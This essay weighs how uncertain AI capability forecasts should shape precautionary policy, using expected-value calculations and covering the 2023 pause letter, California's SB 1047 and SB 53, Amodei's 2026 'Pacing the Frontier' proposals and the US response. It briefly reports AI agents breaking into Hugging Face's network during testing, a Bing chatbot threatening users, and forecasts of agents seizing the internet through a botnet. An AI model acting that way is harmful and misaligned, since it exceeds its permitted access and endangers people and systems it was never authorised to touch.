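After METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier, to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. The uplift formula from the group's August model shows how far a new estimate of AI's help can move a forecast. With Kokotajlo's August uplift of 2, the formula gave May 2028 for an Automated Coder. With Cotra's 10 and his other inputs unchanged, the excess over 1 has to grow only from 9 to 19. That takes a little over five months, which brings the date to April 2027, more than a year earlier. The group may not have made this calculation, and Cotra's figure covers all research labour rather than coding alone.

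Other forecasters have reached similar dates. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These forecasts aren't independent. Todd and the AI Futures Project both rely on data from Anthropic, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post.

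Better data may come from Anthropic and from METR. On 5 November, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks". Six METR employees also have access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of its own risk staff, under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Quarterly figures for Anthropic's pace would be the most useful data either could release, because a yearly average is consistent with a runaway in nine months and with one in nine years.

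## When does an uncertain forecast justify acting early?

A government doesn't always need to know whether runaway progress is nine months or nine years away. Some measures are worth their cost under either forecast, and others under neither. The usual argument for acting before anyone has proven harm has four premises:

1. AI systems with some dangerous capability may arrive soon.
2. That capability could cause grave harm.
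3. If governments wait for proof, they will lose the chance to prevent the harm.
4. The proposed measure would reduce the harm at a tolerable cost.

The conclusion needs all four, and capability forecasts directly support only the first.

### The capability may arrive soon

This premise is easy to satisfy, because "may" only requires a probability too large to ignore. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly sides with those who doubt that superintelligence is imminent. But he finds none of their arguments decisive, and he thinks the chance that they are wrong "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". In his view, the best sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will advance, and don't dispute the direction. He also reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician announced in November, has since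 passed independent verification. Even Ege Erdil, a sceptic, gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is too large to ignore.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reject most of the precautionary argument, but they accept that forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to how forecasters define those milestones. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they think such exams can't even show whether AI will replace workers. A forecast supports early action only if the capability it describes could cause the harm that the action is meant to prevent.

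### Evidence that the capability causes harm

A model can do well on a biology exam without helping anyone make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

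Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though that difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

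The trial can't rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Biology specialists and superforecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, expecting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. But the trial provided a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

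A rule about AI can remove only the risk that AI adds. If beginners would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, then AI adds 0.4 in 1,000. A ban on its use would still leave the original risk of 1 in 1,000.

The evidence on computer attacks is more worrying, partly because an attacker needs no laboratory. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can attack simulated networks. A model that succeeds can carry out the steps of an attack, but it might still fail on a real network, where defenders may notice and respond. The July break-in at Hugging Face reduces that doubt, because OpenAI's agents got past a real company's defences. It is still weak evidence that AI could cause a national blackout or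 a takeover.

The lack of a disaster so far is only weak reassurance. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that nine successful launches preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986 and led engineers to neglect safety warnings. If each launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

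### How likely does the harm have to be?

A simple calculation connects the probability of harm to the decision. Let p be the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, and L the loss it would cause. A measure costs C whatever happens and averts a share f of the loss. Its expected benefit is pfL, so it pays when

p > C / (fL)

A measure with cost C = 1 that averts a fraction f = 0.3 of a loss L = 50 is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 6.7%. If it averts only 5% of the loss (f = 0.05), the probability has to exceed 40%. The measure's effectiveness can therefore matter as much as the forecast, though it gets much less attention.

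The probability p in this formula is the chance that the capability arrives multiplied by the chance that it then causes the harm. Two people who agree on the first chance can still put p at 0.6% and 12% because they disagree on the second. If f is 0.3, the person with the higher estimate should support the measure and the other should oppose it. If f is 0.05, both should oppose it.

The formula also shows when a new capability forecast should change a decision. If the chance of harm given the capability is 20%, the more effective measure is justified when the capability is at least 33% likely. Raising a forecast from 50% to 80% increases the expected benefit but doesn't change the decision, because both are above 33%. The less effective measure would need a capability probability of 200%, so no forecast could justify it.

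Estimating f is difficult because a measure can also increase the risk. For example, a limit that binds only careful developers might let a careless one take the lead. If a measure is equally likely to avert 30% of the loss or add 20% to it, the average f is 0.05, and the required probability rises from 6.7% to 40%.

Supporters of slowing AI development need a forecast of progress in safety as well as one of progress in AI. If a dangerous capability is two years away, halving the pace of development makes it four years away. The extra two years reduce the expected loss only if people use them to make AI safer or to prepare for it.

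### What does waiting cost?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the dilemma to loss of control, a risk whose probability experts dispute more than that of most other risks. If the risk is substantial, governments and researchers need to do a lot of work in advance. But that work costs money, and the danger may never materialise.

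The choice depends on what a government would learn by waiting and how much a delay would weaken the measure. Keep the earlier figures, with f at 0.3, and suppose that the harm has a 10% probability. Acting now is worth

0.1 × 0.3 × 50 − 1 = 0.5

Now suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. If the measure would work just as well a year later, waiting is worth

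0.1 × (0.3 × 50 − 1) = 1.4

Waiting is better in this case because the government pays for the measure only if the danger is real. But if the late measure averts only 10% of the loss, waiting is worth 0.4, so the government should act now. The two choices are equally good if the late measure averts 12% of the loss, which is two-fifths of what the early measure would avert.

Research is rarely that conclusive. If it would detect a real danger only half the time, even with no false alarms, waiting would be justified only if the late measure averted at least 22% of the loss, almost three-quarters of what the early measure would avert.

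A temporary measure can give a government most of the benefits of both acting now and waiting. If the cost of 1 is spread evenly over ten years, and the government drops the measure after a year if research rules out the danger, acting now is worth about 1.3. That is nearly as good as waiting when delay does no damage, and better when delay makes the measure even slightly less effective. This supports the European Commission's requirement that precautionary measures stay open to review. However, the calculation assumes that governments will drop a measure when the evidence no longer supports it, which people who worry about entrenchment doubt.

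The time it takes to pass a law adds to the delay. If a law takes two years from first draft to enforcement, and drafting begins when clear evidence appears six months before the harm, enforcement starts 18 months after the harm. AI models also change during those two years. At the doubling times METR published in January 2026, the time horizons of leading models would grow about 13-fold over that period on the slowest trend and almost 300-fold on the fastest. A law that describes today's models in detail may therefore cover systems that no longer matter by the time it is enforced.

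Irreversible harm is another reason to act early. Nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, or undo a successful takeover. Some harms from regulation are also hard to reverse, such as the loss of an industry that moves abroad, so irreversibility doesn't always favour restriction. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect an intelligence explosion to force people to make many important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They argue that preparation should start now because people won't always be able to leave these decisions to more capable AI systems.

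### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the law professor Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against the strong form of the precautionary principle. He argued that because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, the principle "leads in no direction at all", rather than leading to bad decisions.

Blocking an AI model might delay a medical treatment or deprive cyber defenders of a tool for finding software flaws. An official who must avoid every unproven risk could neither approve the model nor block it.

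Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and sometimes ignore how unlikely a bad outcome is. They also neglect the wider effects of regulation. Hinton's comparison with Chernobyl makes an AI accident much easier to picture than a patient who would have lived if AI had helped researchers find a drug two years earlier.

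This is a good objection to a rule that bans anything nobody has proven safe, but it has little force against weaker precautionary rules. Sunstein grants that regulation doesn't require certainty of harm and that even a low risk may justify it. He compares precaution to insurance and thinks spending heavily to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense. Sunstein's *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) recommends weighing costs against benefits in place of the strict rule.

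The proportional precaution that the European Commission asks for does much the same. A delayed medicine adds to C, and a weaker defence against hackers reduces f. Once both sides count all the risks, most of their remaining disagreement is about what officials should do when nobody has reliable numbers.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no current estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is reliable enough for public policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate roughly how often large asteroids strike from physics and records of thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and politics, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, which varies enormously.

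In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, at least a hundred times as high as any estimate from the lowest quarter of superforecasters.

A good track record isn't enough to show which forecasters to trust about small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports anything below 1%. To show that this forecaster does worse than one who always reports the true probability, researchers would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

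Widely different risk estimates can lead to the same decision. If a measure averts 30% of the loss, a 12% risk justifies it when the loss is at least 28 times the measure's cost. At a 0.38% risk, the loss has to be at least about 880 times the cost. The loss from extinction would exceed both thresholds for almost any affordable measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God if there is any chance of an infinite reward. If the loss is large enough, a tiny and poorly supported probability can justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. The same reasoning would justify the opposite policy if a halt had any chance of making extinction more likely. Officials then have to judge which policy is more likely to prevent extinction, and they can't do that from the probability of extinction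 alone.

They also raise legitimacy, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore want anyone who proposes such limits to justify the numbers behind them. This is a strong argument against banning a type of model on the basis of someone's guess, but a much weaker one against making a company report that its agents broke into somebody else's network.

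A reader replied beneath the essay that if the risk is unknowable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus defends probabilities, arguing that they make forecasters accountable and complement scenarios and verbal predictions.

A government that rejects a measure with a break-even point of 6.7% is acting as though the risk is lower than that or the measure wouldn't work, even if it never states a probability. Officials don't need a precise estimate, but they do need some reason to think the risk is above or below the break-even point. An estimate of 1% to 5% is very imprecise, but it is enough to reject this measure on these figures.

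### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Electrification produced little visible gain in productivity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their workers' jobs. They expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One American system for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

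If they are right, governments will usually have time to see harm coming and respond. This challenges the claim that waiting for proof means losing the chance to prevent harm. The challenge is strongest for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as the loss of most office jobs.

The argument from slow adoption works less well for attacks and accidents. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The July agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested, before customers were using them. AI companies also adopt their own models quickly, so a feedback loop in AI research could become dangerous before hospitals and law firms had changed much.

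For such risks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They suggest defending against cyberattacks by paying people to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. They also suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and closer tracking of dangerous substances to protect against biological attacks. These defences would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

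Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean limits on how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think restrictions would delay access only briefly, because freely available models are only months behind the best private ones. Restrictions would also leave a few companies in control of AI, so a single flaw or theft could do more damage. As a precedent, they cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

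Even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept this argument for modest measures such as government tests before a model's release. They also acknowledge that resilience needs many public bodies to cooperate, and that the US government does this badly. A resilience programme averts no harm if nobody funds it, so its likely f may be much lower than it would be if the programme were fully carried out.

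The biggest difficulty with Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that some of their proposals could make other risks worse. They favour open models because these spread power and give defenders better tools, but they acknowledge that open release risks unleashing a superintelligence nobody can control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, which would work only if governments were warned early enough.

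### Measures that are sound under many forecasts

When forecasts conflict, officials can look for measures that do reasonably well under all of them. The table compares three invented measures against a possible loss of 50. The last three columns give each measure's expected benefit minus its cost.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Break-even probability | If risk is 1% | If risk is 5% | If risk is 20% |
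|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly and effective | 1 | 30% | 6.7% | −0.85 | −0.25 | +2.00 |
| Costly and weak | 1 | 5% | 40% | −0.98 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| Cheap and weak | 0.05 | 5% | 2% | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.45 |

The cheap measure's expected benefits fall slightly short of its cost if the risk is 1%, and exceed it if the risk is 5% or 20%. A government that can't tell which estimate is right has a good reason to adopt the measure. The costly, weak measure averts the same amount of harm, but its cost exceeds its expected benefits under all three estimates.

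Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They say measures such as research support, early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection help whatever AI turns out to be. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also support such measures.

But cheap measures may be insufficient even when people agree on them. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether policies should work if the risk is high. In the table, a government that adopts only the cheap measure when the risk is 20% gains 0.45 and gives up the chance to gain 2. Someone who believes the highest forecasts will therefore see these measures as a reasonable start but a poor substitute for stronger action.

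### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting a policy that commits them heavily. They also called for research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and for a plan that matches policies to different circumstances.

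Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies decide which of their problems to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure and have already happened. A government that acts only on published findings will neglect other harms, however serious.

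They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent years calling for more research before governments acted. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and his co-authors add that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had industry ties that it didn't disclose. A note later added to the article says that several of the 17 had unlisted affiliations, but doesn't name them.

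The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse calls for evidence, but not that such calls are usually wrong. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. In Kapoor and Narayanan's encryption example, the government restricted a technology too readily. These examples don't show whether governments more often wait too long or restrict too readily, because that would require a fair count of both kinds of case.

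In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules early, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 aims for process rules, and found in February 2025 that the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the UK one.

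This leaves less disagreement than the two papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors demanded strong evidence only for heavy commitments, and they also wanted a registry, incident reports and monitoring, though they didn't say what role regulators should play. Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, now recommends "evidence-seeking policies" with Kapoor. The main remaining dispute is whether the law should require developers to provide this information or leave them to volunteer it. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company had sped up, which is a reason to require disclosure and to let outsiders check what is disclosed.

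Casper and colleagues understate the downside of registering models when they call it "practically negligible". Filling in a registration form takes little work, but an outside risk assessment requires skilled staff, and a detailed report could help a competitor or a thief. These downsides are probably small compared with those of a ban, but officials should still consider them.

Process rules, such as requiring quarterly reports on AI research, also take time to produce evidence, so their value depends on the forecast. If runaway progress is nine years away, officials would get 36 reports in which they could notice a change. If it is nine months away, they would get three, and even the first might come too late for a law that takes two years to pass.

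## How have forecasts been used for and against particular laws and pauses?

People who cite forecasts in political disputes rarely state the probabilities and downsides that a decision depends on. They usually argue directly from a forecast to a policy, and four versions of this argument recur.

| Argument | An advocate | What else the advocate has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| AI is near, so slow down | Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development | A pause would make AI safer without handing too much to rivals |
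| AI is near, so get there before rivals | Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted AGI by 2027 and urged the US to build it first | The US can control what it builds |
| AI will change society slowly, so build institutions calmly | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Harm will become visible early enough for governments to respond |
| AI is far off, so regulation is premature | Yann LeCun, who told the Financial Times in 2023 that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat | Governments can write rules quickly once AI gets close |

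Ansari and Aschenbrenner both expect powerful AI soon but want opposite policies. Members of Congress made both arguments at a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the hearing focused on beating China, but Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said nobody should release American or Chinese AI "until we know it's safe". He also said he was writing a bill to require AGI to obey the laws that apply to people.

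A small calculation shows why the forecast can't settle this. Let T be the probability that powerful AI arrives soon. If it does, a slowdown lowers the chance of a disaster by a, and the disaster would cost D. But the slowdown also raises the chance that a rival gets there first by b, which would cost R. Whatever happens, the slowdown has a fixed cost C. It is worthwhile when

T × (aD − bR) > C

With the invented values a = 0.1, D = 100, b = 0.2, R = 30 and C = 1, the bracket (aD − bR) is 4, so slowing down is worthwhile if T is above 25%. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be twice as bad would set R at 60. The bracket is then −2, so no forecast can justify a slowdown, and a shorter timeline is a reason for this person to go faster.

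### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

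The letter calling for a six-month pause contained very little forecasting. Its signatories wrote that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should build minds that might eventually replace them, but they gave no date or probability and didn't explain why six months would be enough. Gary Marcus signed although he doubted that language models would lead to AGI, so a person could support the pause without believing that AGI was near.

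Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded Google's deep-learning team, argued in a joint webcast that a pause would hold back useful research and that human-level AI was still a long way off. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers who study the harms of language models replied that the letter drew attention away from people AI companies were already hurting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the letter lacked technical nuance, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

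No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. GPT-4 was still the strongest model on the market six months later, but that reflects how long a successor takes to build. Musk started an AI company, xAI, the same year.

The letter may have had more influence in Brussels. In April 2023, the members of the European Parliament negotiating the EU's AI Act responded to it publicly, promising rules for very powerful AI and calling for a world summit. But they had been discussing rules for general-purpose models since ChatGPT appeared, so their response doesn't show that the letter changed the Act.

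### California's two bills

The next big dispute was over a proposed law. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke the rules and caused serious harm.

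Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. In an August letter with two other professors, they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and said they were deeply concerned about the next generation of AI, though they conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. The next month, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons.

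LeCun attacked the forecast, saying that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. The other two best-known scientific opponents mostly argued about the bill's design, and someone who expected superintelligence within two years could have agreed with either of them. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who built the image collection that set off the deep-learning boom, wrote in Fortune that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models and leave university researchers without open models to study. Ng argued that the law should regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself, much as it does with electric motors, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb.

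The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought singling out the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

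That last phrase amounts to a request for a better capability forecast. Newsom had accepted the weak form of the precautionary principle, but the warnings from Hinton and Bengio hadn't persuaded him that this bill was the right response. It is doubtful that a better forecast would have. Twelve days before the veto, he told a business conference that he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, and OpenAI, Meta, investors and Nancy Pelosi had all opposed the bill. The veto message gives his official reasons but doesn't show how much each of these pressures influenced him.

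Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead an expert group on frontier AI, and they published their final report in June 2025. They argued that policymakers can act on risks they haven't yet observed, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They weren't sure whether people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but said that if so, doing nothing now would have extremely serious consequences. They mostly recommended ways to get better evidence, including disclosure by developers, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside testing.

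Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called it Wiener's "big comeback", and a year later voters elected him to Congress.

The scientists' warnings were much the same in both years, but the bill had changed a great deal. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic endorsed it outright after giving SB 1047 only lukewarm support. The lighter duties are therefore the more likely explanation for the different result. The expert report probably also helped, because it gave Newsom something like the analysis he had asked for and an opponent of SB 1047 had led it.

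### Amodei's three proposals

Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeatedly changed his advice to governments in 2026, each time citing new evidence and a new forecast. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politics to Treebeard, the tree creature in "The Lord of the Rings" who needs a whole day to say hello. He expected what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

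Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had supported laws like SB 53, which require companies to disclose information, because he thought the risks weren't clear enough for more precise rules. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed what a frontier model could do to computer security, and called for mandatory outside testing and an agency with the power to block a model. Part of his case for stricter rules was a forecast, reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow.

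That summer, about 1,300 people signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reproduced in *Import AI 467*. Many worked at the leading AI companies, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of several companies. They wrote that it is "hard to predict exactly how much" automated research will speed up AI, but they saw a real risk that progress would outrun people's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. When timelines are uncertain, this request is easier to defend than a call to slow down, because developing a means of slowing down that is never needed does much less harm than an unnecessary halt.

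On 12 September, Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In an earlier essay, he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He said he had changed his mind because of the faster progress since the middle of the year and the break-in at Hugging Face. He forecast that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

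His plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress, which needs an exemption from US competition law. Third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, which lets others watch the company without slowing it.

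Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of the three had committed to a specific pace. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

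*Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that Hinton called the warning sensible and described estimates of the risk as guesses based on instinct. He put the risk well above 1% and well below 99%, so his support for slowing down doesn't depend on a precise forecast. He thinks it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them.

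Critics on the right questioned Amodei's motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that strict rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and protect large ones like Anthropic. This objection is weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, which would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The September plan for rival companies to agree on limits is more open to the objection, because competition law exists to prevent such agreements.

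Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes his announcement, in which he proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

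A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in a race, but it slows progress only slightly. At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it probably didn't, that figure would fall to 92. The Indian Express reported that critics have accused the company of contradicting itself by calling for a slowdown while METR finds it speeding up.

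Amodei is the best example in these disputes of someone whose position a forecast may have changed. He publicly rejected a slowdown, later asked for one, and named the evidence that moved him. But one of his two reasons was a demonstrated break-in, not a forecast, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered.

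### Trump's refusal and the race with China

President Donald Trump replied two days after the September essay. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

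These remarks make sense only if AI is about to become extremely powerful. Trump and Bessent seem to accept a strong capability forecast and reject the risk forecast, which puts them close to Aschenbrenner's position in the table. More evidence that AI is advancing fast won't change their minds unless it also shows that Americans could lose control of the technology.

Two company heads disagreed with Amodei. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown, rejected Hinton's risk figure. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security. A company can delay a model when it finds a problem, but that doesn't relieve the competitive pressure that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories described.

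The Trump administration already opposed strict AI rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and argued that the US needed a single national framework to keep pace with China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, wanted Congress to go further and stop states from enforcing laws based on "the smallest possibility of existential disaster". This argument against strong precaution doesn't depend on when someone expects advanced AI to arrive. In March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that concentrated on "demonstrable harms".

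Trump administration officials who had resisted rules based on forecasts of harm took a step towards precaution once Mythos Preview had demonstrated its capabilities. In early May, after previews of the model had raised fears of faster cyberattacks, the administration considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the government's review of new drugs. The administration settled for a voluntary arrangement, according to TVW, in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

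China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The criticism has some basis, because Amodei wants to restrict chip sales to China while asking China to cooperate.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled the decision to pause AI development as a game between a leader and a laggard. The New Indian Express summarises four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but not if it loses access to chips. If that is right, a convincing risk forecast would be most useful in China, the laggard, and the US would gain by sharing its data on AI accidents. But China would have reason to distrust a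 warning from a rival that wants it to stop.

Later in September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The preceding month of warnings may well have prompted the accord. But Trump had just called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, and Huang had dismissed Hinton's figure as unscientific. Both could sign because the accord did not require them to accept a forecast or make any legally enforceable concession.

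### The Dublin meeting

Hinton's appearance before the EU's leaders on 13 November is the most direct case of a scientist taking a forecast to heads of government. The forecast didn't cause the meeting. Stratfor's *EU* (2026) reports that António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, was already planning a debate on AI in July, almost four months before Hinton repeated Christiano's 18-month figure.

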